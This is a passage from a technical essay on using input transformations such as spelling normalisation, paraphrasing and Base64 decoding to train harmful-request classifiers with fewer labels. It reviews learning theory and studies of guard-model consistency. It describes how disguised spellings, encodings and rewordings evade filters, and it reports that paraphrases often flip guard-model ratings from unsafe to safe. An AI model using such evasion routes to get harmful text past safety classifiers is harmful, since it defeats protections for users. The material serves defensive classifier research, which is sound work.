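Keeping 1,000 dimensions also seems strange in this construction, because once the designer has found the line between the means, the other 999 directions contribute only noise. If the transformation kept only that line, the classifier would receive a single number per example, and with 100 examples per class its error would be within a tenth of a percentage point of the Bayes error. Turgeman and Tirer study large values of k because their approximation requires them and because practical transformations usually keep many dimensions. Such transformations don't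 isolate the one direction that matters, so the paper's moderate values of k are a more realistic guide than the best case of one dimension.

A company that runs a chatbot can easily collect unlabelled prompts, so using them to reduce the number of labels it needs may be very worthwhile. This is less clear for a new attack, because unlabelled examples of it are likely to be scarce too.

### The simulation

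To check the formula, Turgeman and Tirer simulated the model with 2,000 dimensions, a map that reduced them to 1,000, and two separations, S = 0.5625 and S = 2.25. One class had a quarter as many training examples as the other, half as many, or the same number. For each setting, they trained the classifier on raw and on transformed points, tested both on a large new sample, and averaged the gain over 100 trials. The measured gains closely matched the theoretical ones in every setting. Each curve had a single peak, which was higher for the larger separation.

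These trials used a map built from the true μ. Further trials used a map learned from 50,000 unlabelled points and showed the same trends, but with a visible gap between the measured and theoretical gains. The gap was smaller with 5 million unlabelled points. Among maps that kept 500, 1,000 or 1,500 dimensions, the gain was larger when the map removed more dimensions.

The simulated data follow the model exactly, so the results mainly confirm that the approximation is accurate at these sizes. The image experiments test whether real data behave the same way.

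### Experiments on noisy images

The first of these experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Turgeman and Tirer added random noise at one of two levels to the training and test images. They then trained a ResNet18 neural network on either the noisy images or versions cleaned by a denoising network. They varied the number of labelled images from 1,000 to 35,000 and repeated the training six times for each setting.

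The second used Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes and larger images. In place of denoising, an encoder trained on all the noisy images, without their labels, turned each one into 256 numbers. A ResNet50 classified the noisy images directly, and a smaller network classified the encoded ones, with three runs for each setting. The table shows error rates for equal classes, taken from the paper's appendices.

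| Images and transformation | Labelled images | Error without | Error with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, less noise, denoising | 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% | 11% |
| | 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% | 18% |
| | 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, more noise, denoising | 1,000 | 74.5% | 64.8% | 13% |
| | 3,000 | 67.9% | 58.3% | 14% |
| | 35,000 | 45.4% | 43.2% | 5% |
| Mini-ImageNet, less noise, encoding | 5,000 | 80.0% | 48.7% | 39% |
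| | 10,000 | 74.6% | 45.0% | 40% |
| | 50,000 | 40.1% | 36.6% | 9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, more noise, encoding | 5,000 | 85.5% | 60.9% | 29% |
| | 10,000 | 79.7% | 57.3% | 28% |
| | 50,000 | 50.0% | 48.2% | 4% |

The transformation reduced the average error at every sample size and noise level in these four series, and the gain shrank considerably as labels became plentiful, as the theory predicts. Because the classifiers were deep networks rather than nearest-mean classifiers, these results are good evidence that the benefit extends beyond the model covered by the proof. They are also evidence against the argument that a large network can learn any useful transformation by itself, at least when it has only a few thousand labelled images.

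The rise at small sample sizes is less convincing. On CIFAR-10 with less noise, the gain rises from 11% at 1,000 images to 18% at 5,000. With more noise, it rises by only about one point, well within the variation between runs. On Mini-ImageNet, it barely rises in one series and falls slightly from the start in the other. The Mini-ImageNet experiments may not have included samples small enough to show the rise, since even 5,000 images are 50 per class.

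As predicted, the peak gain is larger with cleaner data in both experiments. On Mini-ImageNet the difference is large (40% with less noise, 29% with more). On CIFAR-10 it depends on a single sample size, 5,000 images. Without that result, the highest gain with less noise would be 13.6%, slightly below the 14.1% with more noise.

Encoding produced much larger gains than denoising, but the two experiments used different images and networks. Turgeman and Tirer therefore also tried encoding on CIFAR-10, with an encoder trained on 45,000 unlabelled noisy images, and again found larger gains than from denoising. They suggest that encoding may suit classification better, though perhaps not tasks that depend on position, such as locating objects. However, the encoding experiments changed the classifier as well as the input, so some of the gain may come from replacing a large network with one that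 is easier to train on a small sample.

A further experiment replaced the denoiser, which had been trained on clean images, with one trained only on noisy images, using a statistical estimate of the error instead of a comparison with the clean original. The results were similar, so the gain doesn't seem to require clean examples. This matters for text, where it is often unclear what the "clean" version of a prompt would be.

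### From images to prompts

The theorem shows that a helpful transformation exists for each finite sample, but not that any particular paraphraser or normaliser is one. The map A qualifies because it preserves the separation between the classes (‖Aμ‖ = ‖μ‖), and a transformation that loses part of that separation can raise the error. Nobody knows how to check the equivalent condition for a paraphraser without labels. Turgeman and Tirer leave open which unsupervised processing is best for a given task, and they have no theory yet for non-linear processing, which would include any rewriting of text.

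Their method of finding the right direction from unlabelled data would probably fail on prompts. It works because, in their model, only the difference between classes makes the data spread out more in one direction than in another. Prompts also differ in language, topic, length and tone, and these differences are probably much larger than the difference between harmful and harmless requests. In a mixture of English and Zulu prompts, the direction of greatest spread would very likely separate the languages.

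The rarity of harmful prompts makes this worse. The calculation of Σ places the origin halfway between the class means, which is where the average of all the points lies in a half-and-half mixture. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the average lies almost exactly at the benign mean. With S = 2.25, the extra spread around the average along the line between the classes then falls from 2.25σ² to about 0.009σ², which would be extremely hard to detect among 2,000 noisy directions. A designer could collect a more balanced set of unlabelled prompts, but would need some way of finding likely harmful ones, which is part of what the classifier is being built to do.

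In the image experiments, the experimenters also added the noise themselves, at random and without regard to the class, so removing it could not remove intended evidence about the label. Odd spelling in a prompt isn't random in this way, because people trying to get past a filter use it more than others do.

The formula may also exaggerate how much estimation error a transformation can remove. An embedding from an 8-billion-parameter language model typically contains about 4,000 numbers. If errors were evenly split between two equally common classes, the F1 scores given earlier from *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* for Llama embeddings would correspond to error rates of about 16% with the full training set and 21% with 100 samples. In the model, a Bayes error of 16% means that S is about 1, and with 50 examples per class in 4,000 dimensions, the nearest-mean classifier's error would be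 about 44%, far above the 21% estimated for the real classifier. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but it suggests that embeddings of prompts vary substantially in far fewer than 4,000 directions. If so, a further transformation would have less estimation error to remove than the embedding's length implies.

The reason for the gain carries over best, and it doesn't require the transformed input to be shorter. The denoiser in the CIFAR-10 experiment reduced the error even though it returned images of the same size, presumably because its outputs varied less in ways unrelated to their class. In the nearest-mean model, making every point identical in some direction has the same effect as deleting that direction, because it then adds the same amount to both distances. A paraphraser could do something similar to an embedding if it gave all prompts the same tone and level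 of formality. The embedding would contain as many numbers as before, but the classifier would have fewer irrelevant differences to average out.

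## The case for: many wordings that share one label

Treating equivalent spellings as one input can also reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. If a request has 32 spellings that all deserve the same label, a classifier that treats them as one input can learn the label from a single example, while one that treats them as unrelated may need an example of each.

Suppose a classifier has to learn to label 50 requests. Each request contains five letters that a user can replace with a look-alike digit, giving 2⁵ = 32 spellings per request and 1,600 possible prompts in total. The classifier repeats the label of any prompt it saw in training and guesses on the rest. If all 1,600 prompts are equally common, 200 random labelled examples leave about 88% of them unseen, and the error is about 44%. Normalising the spelling first reduces the 1,600 prompts to 50. The same 200 examples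 then leave under 2% of them unseen, and the error is 0.9%. Without normalisation, the classifier would need about 6,400 examples, 32 times as many, to reach the same error.

The saving is smaller if most people spell normally. If 90% of prompts use the ordinary spelling and the rest are spread evenly over the other 31, the error on raw prompts is about 6%, not 44%. But the classifier is still guessing on nearly all the disguised prompts, which are the ones an operator most wants it to catch. (All these numbers are invented.)

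### Orbits and canonical forms

The theory describes the variants of an input with a group of transformations. A set of transformations is a group if it includes leaving the input unchanged, if applying one member after another always has the same effect as a single member, and if every member can be undone by a member of the set. Swapping a letter with its look-alike digit fits this definition because a second swap restores the original. The orbit of a prompt is the set of all prompts that the group can turn it into, such as the 32 spellings above. Every prompt belongs to exactly one orbit.

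A canonical form is one chosen member of each orbit. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) defines a canonical map c as one where c(x) belongs to the orbit of x and c gives the same output for every member of that orbit. A normaliser that restores ordinary spelling is a canonical map. It isn't a member of the group, because every member of a group can be inverted, and the spelling the user typed can't be recovered from the normaliser's output.

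If the correct label never changes within an orbit, the canonical form is a sufficient statistic, so the Bayes error stays the same.

### Counting with the VC dimension

Real classifiers do more than memorise, so the theory needs a measure of how many separate facts a family of classifiers might have to learn. The usual measure is the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

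For example, the family of rules that flag any prompt whose score exceeds some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. It can give a single prompt either label, but it can't give two prompts every combination of labels, because no threshold flags a prompt with a score of 0.2 without also flagging one with a score of 0.6. The memorising classifier can give its 1,600 prompts any combination of labels, so its VC dimension is 1,600.

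If some rule in the family makes no errors, the number of random examples that a learner needs is roughly

m ≈ (VC + log(1/δ)) / ε,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the error that the designer will tolerate and δ is the probability of an unlucky sample that leads to a larger error. This is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, adapt the VC dimension to orbits in two ways:

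- The VC dimension across orbits, VCₐₒ, is the largest number of inputs from different orbits that the family can label in every possible way.
- The VC dimension of orbits, VCₒ, adds a restriction. It counts only the rules that give one label to the whole orbit of each of those inputs.

VCₒ is never larger than VCₐₒ, which is never larger than the ordinary VC dimension.

In their counting example, each of k upright photographs can be rotated to n angles. A family of classifiers flexible enough to label every rotated version separately has a VC dimension of nk, but both orbit-based dimensions are only k. With 50 requests and 32 spellings of each, the dimension falls from 1,600 to 50, and the number of examples given by the formula falls by almost the same factor.

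This saving depends on the classifier family being flexible enough to tell the variants apart. A linear classifier on 4,000-dimensional embeddings has a VC dimension of 4,001 however many spellings each request has. If it can also label 4,001 different requests in every possible way, VCₐₒ is 4,001 too, and the formula predicts no saving. Normalisation may still help such a classifier by removing irrelevant variation, as in the nearest-mean model, but this argument would not explain the benefit.

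### What the bounds say

Shao and colleagues assume throughout that the true label is certain and the same for every member of an orbit. They distinguish three settings by what the family of classifiers contains. Their results for data augmentation assume that the learner adds every variant of each training example and picks the classifier in the family that best fits the enlarged set.

| Setting | Best rule in the family | Examples the best learner needs | Data augmentation |
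|---|---|---|---|
| Invariantly realisable | Correct on all real prompts and all their variants | About VCₒ/ε | About VCₐₒ/ε is enough, and some families need that many |
| Relaxed realisable | Correct on all real prompts, but perhaps not on variants that nobody sends | About VCₐₒ/ε | Can need far more than training on the original examples |
| Agnostic | Possibly wrong on some real prompts | About VCₐₒ/ε² in the worst case | Not optimal |

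In the agnostic setting, ε is the error above that of the best rule in the family.

Another of their theorems is relevant to the argument that a large network can learn any useful transformation by itself. For any family, they construct a group for which VCₐₒ is at most 5, but any learner that doesn't know the group still needs about as many examples as the ordinary VC dimension requires. They take a set of inputs that the family can label in every way and split it at random into two orbits. A learner that knows the split needs only one label from each orbit. Without knowing the split, it can only guess the labels of inputs it hasn't seen.

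Knowing the variants can therefore replace a great many labels, and no training method can make up for not knowing them. But the theorem relies on a random split that a classifier could not infer from anything it learned elsewhere. Substituting "0" for "o" is well known online, so a pretrained classifier may already have learned it.

### Canonical forms compared with augmentation

In *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, Lin and Levie (2025) distinguish augmentation, which spreads the labels over many transformed versions of each example, from canonicalization, which maps each example to one preferred version.

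Augmentation isn't optimal even in the most favourable setting, partly because it uses invariance only on the training examples. It trains the classifier to fit all 32 spellings of each training request, but the classifier may still give different labels to the 32 spellings of a new request. The optimal learner of Shao and colleagues also considers the variants of the new prompt, and rules out a label if no rule in the family could give it to the prompt and all its variants. This learner has to construct a new prediction function for every prompt it classifies, which would be impractical for a chatbot with millions of users.

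A canonical form does enforce invariance on new prompts, because the classifier receives the same input for every spelling. The main theorems of Shao and colleagues don't cover this procedure, but a bound for it follows from their definitions. The derivation below is not theirs.

1. Any two different canonical forms come from different orbits. A set of canonical forms that the family can label in every way is therefore one of the sets that VCₐₒ counts, so the VC dimension of the family on canonical forms is at most VCₐₒ.
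2. In the invariantly realisable setting, the family contains a rule h* that is correct on every real prompt and all its variants. Since c(x) is a variant of x, h*(c(x)) = h*(x) = y. The family therefore still contains a rule that makes no errors after the transformation.
3. The ordinary formula then applies to the transformed examples, with a VC dimension of at most VCₐₒ. About VCₐₒ/ε examples are enough, the same as for augmentation.

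The derivation also works in the relaxed setting if every canonical form is a prompt that people send, because h* is correct on all such prompts. This is a reason to normalise towards ordinary spelling rather than an artificial code. A small classifier may have a good rule only for ordinary English.

Canonical forms do not always reach the lower number, VCₒ/ε. An example from Shao and colleagues can be restated as 20 requests, each with an ordinary and an odd spelling. Every rule in the family flags exactly ten of the ordinary spellings and none of the odd ones. Suppose only ten of the requests occur, always in the ordinary spelling, and all ten are harmless.

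No rule in this family flags both spellings of any request. A learner that knows the correct rule is in the family and treats both spellings alike can therefore conclude, without any labels, that every real request is harmless. A learner trained with augmentation can't use this conclusion, because it has to pick a rule from the family, and every rule flags ten ordinary spellings. If its training data include four of the ten real requests, it must flag ten of the other 16 ordinary spellings. If it picks at random, it will wrongly flag, on average, nearly four of the six unseen real requests.

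Normalising to the ordinary spelling leads to the same mistakes. No rule flags an odd spelling, so normalising to the odd spelling would avoid them, but only because all the real requests happen to be harmless. The family is artificial, but it shows that two canonical forms with the same guarantee can perform very differently.

In experiments by Sverdlov and colleagues, canonical forms and augmentation performed about equally well. One task was to recognise three-dimensional shapes that each had eight equivalent orientations. Accuracy was 72.9% without any method for handling the equivalence and 74.2% with either a canonical form or augmentation, though augmentation took noticeably longer to train. Averaging the network's output over all eight orientations gave 76.0%. On a set of molecules, the researchers compared augmentation with two canonical forms in nine configurations and found no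 statistically significant difference in any of them. These experiments did not use text, but they give little reason to expect a large difference between the two methods when the variants are few and known.

### When augmentation hurts

Augmentation can also be worse than doing nothing. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with photographs in which land birds always appear against land and water birds against water. The transformations either keep the background or swap it for the other one, which doesn't change the species. The classifier can use only two rules, both of which depend only on the background. One labels every bird on water a water bird, and the other labels every bird on water a land bird.

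Training on the original photographs is trivial because one labelled photograph is enough to identify the right rule, and that rule makes no errors on natural photographs.

Augmentation adds a copy of each training photograph with the other background and the same label. Each rule is now right on exactly one photograph in each pair, so the learner has no basis for choosing between the rules. Shao and colleagues prove that, in this example, any learner that can't tell original photographs from transformed ones needs more labels as the number of different photographs grows. They conclude that an optimal learner in the relaxed and agnostic settings must keep track of which examples are original.

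A canonical form does no better here. Suppose the transformation puts every bird on land, or replaces every background with plain grey. Both rules depend only on the background, so each rule now gives every photograph the same label. If half the birds are of each kind, the error is 50% whichever rule the learner picks and however many labels are available.

The photographs still show which kind of bird each one contains, so the Bayes error is still zero. In the three-part split of the error, the whole 50% comes from the limits of the model family. A model from a larger family that could detect beaks and feet would label the birds correctly, including a duck on land, which the background rule would get wrong.

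A comparable family of classifiers for prompts would only count odd characters. If nearly all the harmful prompts in the data are disguised and nearly all the harmless ones are not, this family learns a fairly accurate rule from a handful of examples, and normalisation makes that rule useless. The rule would also block a harmless chemistry question from a student who types digits in place of letters. Whether losing the rule matters depends on how often such questions appear and on whether the designer has a classifier that can use the content instead.

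### Choosing the canonical form

Sverdlov and colleagues explain why some canonical forms help more than others. They measure the size of a set of inputs by its covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain the whole set. A smaller covering number gives a tighter upper bound on the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its error on new data. For a finite group, they prove that

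N(orbits) ≤ N(canonical forms) ≤ N(all inputs) ≤ |G| × N(orbits),

where N is the covering number and |G| is the number of transformations in the group. The bound for a classifier that reads canonical forms therefore lies between the bound for one with the invariance built in and the bound for one that ignores it. The researchers note that these bounds may not be tight.

How much using canonical forms helps depends on whether similar inputs keep similar canonical forms. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each number shares its label with its negative. Dropping the minus sign gives an ideal canonical form, because numbers that were close together stay close. Another valid choice is to use the positive version for numbers larger than 0.5 in size and the negative version for the rest. This leaves 0.51 unchanged but sends 0.49 to −0.49. The two nearly identical inputs end up far apart, so a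 label for one helps less in classifying the other.

The researchers tested this on shapes described by lists of 1,024 points, where the order of the list doesn't matter. They compared two ways of sorting the points. Sorting by coordinates can give two similar shapes very different lists. This happens much less when the points are sorted along a Hilbert curve, a path that winds through the whole space. The table shows test accuracy on 40 classes of shape.

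| Training shapes | No canonical form | Sorted by coordinates | Sorted along a Hilbert curve | Network with built-in invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,230 | 30.7% | 50.4% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| 2,460 | 34.3% | 57.3% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| 4,920 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 9,840 | 43.3% | 70.0% | 74.8% | 75.9% |

With the better canonical form, training on 1,230 shapes gave higher accuracy than training on 9,840 without one. This is strong evidence that a canonical form can reduce the number of labels needed, although the simple network in the first three columns was far from the best available for the task. The reduction is likely to be smaller for text, because a list of 1,024 points has far more orderings than any request has plausible spellings.

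The Hilbert ordering reduced the error more when there were more labels, by 42% with 1,230 training shapes and by 56% with 9,840. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the relative gain first rises with the number of labels and then falls. These experiments may not have used enough labels to reach the decline.

Character normalisation probably preserves the similarity between prompts well, since it changes only a few characters. Reducing a prompt to its intent may not, because a language model could summarise two nearly identical prompts in quite different sentences.

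### Where paraphrasing departs from the theory

Paraphrases do not form a group. A paraphraser may not be able to undo its own rewriting, and small changes of meaning can accumulate. "How do I get into my car without the key?" is close to "How do I get into a car without the key?", which is close to "How do I break into a locked car?" Each step might pass as a paraphrase, but an annotator could reasonably give the first and last questions different labels. If all three belonged to one orbit, they would need to share a label under the theory.

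Most of what Shao and colleagues prove about augmentation requires the transformations to form a group, and they leave open how to state guarantees without one. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, drop this requirement but also change the goal. Their learner has to be accurate under every transformation in a given set. For a finite set, the number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension plus the logarithm of the number of transformations. Protection against 1,000 rewritings therefore adds only about ten to the VC dimension in this bound, up to a constant factor. This is encouraging for a designer who wants the classifier to withstand rewording, but it only limits how many extra examples that robustness requires and doesn't show that the classifier will need fewer labels than before.

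A paraphraser isn't a canonical map either. Applying a canonical map a second time changes nothing, because its output is already in canonical form. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models paraphrase sentences, then paraphrase the output, for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings instead of settling on one, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. On a similarity scale where 1 is an exact match with that earlier version, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences and Llama3-70B scored 0.60.

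The wordings also became less varied over the rounds, so repeated paraphrasing seems to narrow the range of forms. But each chain in the main experiment began with a different sentence, so the experiment did not test whether two wordings of the same request would end up alike. If a paraphraser reduced 32 wordings to four instead of one, the memorising classifier would need roughly an eighth as many labels, not a thirty-second.

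A designer without a canonical form can average the classifier's scores over several rewritings. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) prove, for frozen language models, that the number of random rewritings needed to approximate the average over the whole group grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. For example, a prompt with 20 replaceable letters has about a million spellings, but by their bound about 480 random respellings are enough, with 95% probability, to halve the typical deviation from the full average. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a normaliser needs only one pass. Their main examples are exact rewritings, such as reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, so the result doesn't show how well averaging works for paraphrases, which may change the prompt's meaning.

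Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) show in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that such drift, which makes the invariance only approximate, adds a term to the error bound for augmentation. The term grows with the distance between the original inputs of each class and their transformed versions.

If a paraphraser placed in front of a classifier changes the meaning of 3% of prompts enough to reverse the correct label, even a classifier that labels every rewritten prompt correctly will be wrong on 3% of the originals. That error is small compared with the memorising classifier's 44% on raw prompts with 32 equally common spellings. But if a classifier already recognises most rewordings and has an error of 4% on raw prompts, the paraphraser could improve its accuracy by at most one percentage point.

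## Whether the classifier already knows what the transformation supplies

A transformation helps most when it supplies knowledge that the classifier lacks or can't use. A normaliser contains a table of digits that stand for letters. A paraphrasing model has learned from a large amount of text which words can replace each other. This knowledge doesn't come from the labelled prompts, but a classifier that starts without it would have to learn it from them. A classifier that already treats "ir0n" and "iron" alike gains nothing from the table.

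A classifier built on a language model can't always use what the model has learned. The model may recognise Base64, but a logistic regression trained on its embeddings can only use a weighted sum of the embedding values. If no weighted sum separates encoded harmful prompts from encoded harmless ones, decoding the text first may help as much as if the model had never been trained on Base64.

### Usable information

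Mutual information can't measure this difference because it is defined for a model with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues define a measure that depends on the model, called predictive V-information or usable information.

V is the predictive family, the set of models the reader may use. Each model f takes a prompt x and gives every label y a probability, f[x](y). It can also take an empty input, ∅, in which case it can only predict from how common each label is. One technical condition is that for any prediction a model in V can make, V must also contain a model that makes that prediction for every input. This means the reader can always ignore the prompt, which many neural networks can do by setting some weights to zero.

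The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that the family can achieve:

H_V(y | x) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all models f in V.

A model that gives the true label a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that gives it 99% has a surprise of about 0.01 bits. H_V(y) is the same quantity with the empty input in place of the prompt. Usable information is the difference:

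I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x).

The V-information between the prompt and the label is never negative, and it is zero if the prompt has nothing to do with the label. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful and benign prompts are equally common, and that 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of benign ones mention a dangerous procedure. Half the prompts in each class are in Base64. The family V contains only rules that look for the procedure in plain text.

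| | Raw prompts | Decoded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the label | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Usable information for V | 0.091 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Error of the best rule in V | 35% | 20% |

Decoding triples the usable information but leaves the mutual information unchanged. If V also contained rules that decode Base64, the usable information would already be 0.278 bits before decoding, and decoding would add nothing.

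The encrypted message mentioned earlier is a more extreme case. It has almost no usable information for ordinary language-processing models until someone decrypts it, although decryption leaves the mutual information unchanged. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data Checklist* that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. They disagree only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

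Processing can also reduce usable information. In the earlier two-cue example, normalisation removes the spelling cue, so a classifier family that can use both cues loses usable information.

The definition uses the best model in V, however many labels it would take to find that model. Usable information therefore accounts for error from the limits of the model family, but not for estimation error. For a large network that could learn to decode Base64, decoding the input doesn't change the usable information, even if there are too few labels for the network to learn how.

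### Estimating usable information before and after

In practice, a designer has to estimate usable information from a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from N labelled examples. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|true value − estimate| ≤ 4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

Here R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit pure noise on N examples. It is larger for more flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does. The estimate is therefore more reliable with more examples and a simpler family, but a family that is too simple may miss the relationship between prompt and label.

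This bound is of little use when labels are scarce. Suppose no model in V ever gives a label a probability below 1%, so B is about 4.6 nats. With 300 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 1.44 nats, more than twice the label's maximum possible entropy of 0.69 nats. Reducing that term to 0.05 nats would take about 250,000 examples. Real estimates are probably much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

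Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, describe a practical method. They fine-tune one model on the inputs and another on empty inputs, then measure each model's average surprise on held-out examples. A designer who wants to test a transformation doesn't need the model with empty inputs, because H_V(y) cancels:

I_V(T(x) → y) − I_V(x → y) = H_V(y | x) − H_V(y | T(x)).

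We can test this by training the classifier once on raw prompts and once on transformed ones, then comparing the average log loss on the same held-out prompts.

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that the gap between estimated and true usable information is negligible, but warn that this may not hold if the dataset is too small. With few labels, neither trained model comes close to the best in its family, so the comparison reflects estimation error as well as usable information. This is arguably an advantage here, since the designer wants to know which classifier works better after training on the available labels.

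The held-out set also has to be large enough to detect the gain. If the change in surprise varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 bit, 300 held-out prompts give a standard error of about 0.06 bits. That would be small enough to detect the gain of 0.19 bits in the Base64 example, but not a gain of 0.05 bits. These 300 labels can't be used for training.

Surprise is more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. After ten passes through the data, estimated usable information was at its lowest for every model, although accuracy had fallen only slightly. The probability the models gave to the correct label had dropped long before they began to predict the wrong one. A fair test of a transformation would therefore stop both training runs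 at their best point.

The same method scores each example by how much the input reduces the surprise of its true label. A designer can average these scores separately over disguised and ordinary prompts to see whether a normaliser helps a lot with the few disguised prompts but leaves the rest unchanged. An overall average would hide this difference.

Zhang and colleagues turn such comparisons into pass-or-fail tests, with a tolerance of 0.01 bits for errors in the estimate. One test can check whether a transformation is sufficient for a given family. The designer trains one model on the transformed text and another on the transformed and original text together. The transformation fails if adding the original reduces the surprise by more than the tolerance.

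The result of any such test depends on the dataset. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Zhang and colleagues found 0.649 bits of usable information for DistilGPT2, a small language model. A list of offensive words alone accounted for 0.563 bits. On this measure, a transformation that kept only the listed words would preserve 87% of the usable information. Zhang and colleagues point out that real hate speech is more nuanced than that, so a transformation that appears to lose little information on this dataset could be a very bad choice in practice.

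### How guard models respond to paraphrases

Guard models start from language models trained on far more text than any list of synonyms contains. If they fully used what they learned from that text, rewording an input would not change how they classify it. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested this on six open guard models, each of which scores the safety of a chatbot's response from 0 to 1. Because the models scored responses rather than requests, the results apply only indirectly to harmful-request classifiers.

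Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, generated the responses from prompts in the ToxiGen dataset. It also paraphrased each response and judged whether the paraphrase kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip if at least one paraphrase of a response moved the score across 0.5. The table groups flip rates by the original score, with "unsafe" meaning 0.25 or less and "safe" 0.75 or more. The last two columns give accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses with human labels, before and after the training described below.

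| Guard model | Flips, unsafe | Flips, ambiguous | Flips, safe | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
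| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Rewording almost never made the classifier change a confident "safe" rating to "unsafe", but it often caused the opposite change, which is more dangerous because it lets harmful text through. The exact rates for responses first rated unsafe are less certain. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that these groups contained few responses, and a response counted as changed if even one of its paraphrases received a different rating.

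Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs scored by people, only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent met the paper's own threshold for similarity. Raising the required confidence brought this above 90%, but Qwen then identified fewer than 7% of the truly equivalent pairs. The share of bad paraphrases in the experiment was probably lower than 36%, because only about a quarter of the pairs in the standard set were equivalent. Still, in one of the paper's examples, Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 for "Don't let anyone in" to 0.90 for "Prevent any unauthorized access", and a careful human might also judge the second sentence more leniently.

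A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Pinneri and Louizos had people write and check 15 to 18 ways of declining to answer. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of them an average score above 0.95, but after some user prompts its score for "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" differed from its score for the standard refusal by as much as 0.99. This is good evidence that even an 8-billion-parameter guard model doesn't fully use what it has learned about wording.

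### Teaching consistency without labels

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. For each set of paraphrases, they computed one target score from the model's own outputs and trained the model to score every paraphrase closer to that target. This needed no human labels. Knowledge of which texts mean the same thing came from the paraphraser, as it comes from a designer who transforms the input, but the deployed model still read the original text.

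The choice of target mattered a lot. Using the mean or median score as the target reduced flips but lowered accuracy by 0.6% to 1.5% on average. Mean targets tended to push every score towards "safe", so some models became consistent mainly because they no longer gave anything a confidently unsafe score.

In the method that worked, the target depends on how the paraphrases' scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which keeps it near the less safe majority. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile, just below the median for caution.

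With this target, average flip rates fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the model. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, or about 2.5% relative to the starting accuracy, though the smaller Granite Guardian became very slightly less accurate. The two ShieldGemma models remained below 50% accuracy, so their gains mean little.

The consistency carried over only partly to new styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. Responses confidently classified as unsafe flipped less often in all six models, but those confidently classified as safe flipped more often in three, with the rate rising from 19% to 27% in the larger Granite Guardian.

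These results suggest that outside knowledge of paraphrases can improve a guard model, but only slightly. Consistency training removed more than half the flips but corrected fewer than two responses in a hundred. The two measurements used different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but sensitivity to wording probably causes only a small share of these models' errors. Putting a paraphraser in front of them might not improve accuracy much more than the training did. A classifier trained on only 300 labels could benefit far more.

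Models also appear to be sensitive to the wording of requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested chat models, not guard models, on dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmful or a harmless purpose. Each model answered five paraphrases of every prompt. Many sets of paraphrases received both safe and unsafe answers, and for GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models, small changes of wording seemed to be enough to switch the answer from one to the other. Knowing more about language evidently doesn't guarantee a stable verdict on borderline requests.

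The cause may lie partly in how developers train guard models. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that training a model to predict a label from text encourages it to rely on shortcuts. Their guard model instead estimates how probable the text would be under each label, harmful or harmless, and picks the label that makes the text more probable. It had the best average rank on seven benchmarks and wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts that looked unsafe. If these findings hold up, changing the classifier could fix some of the problems that designers hope to fix by changing the input.

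### What pretrained representations already contain

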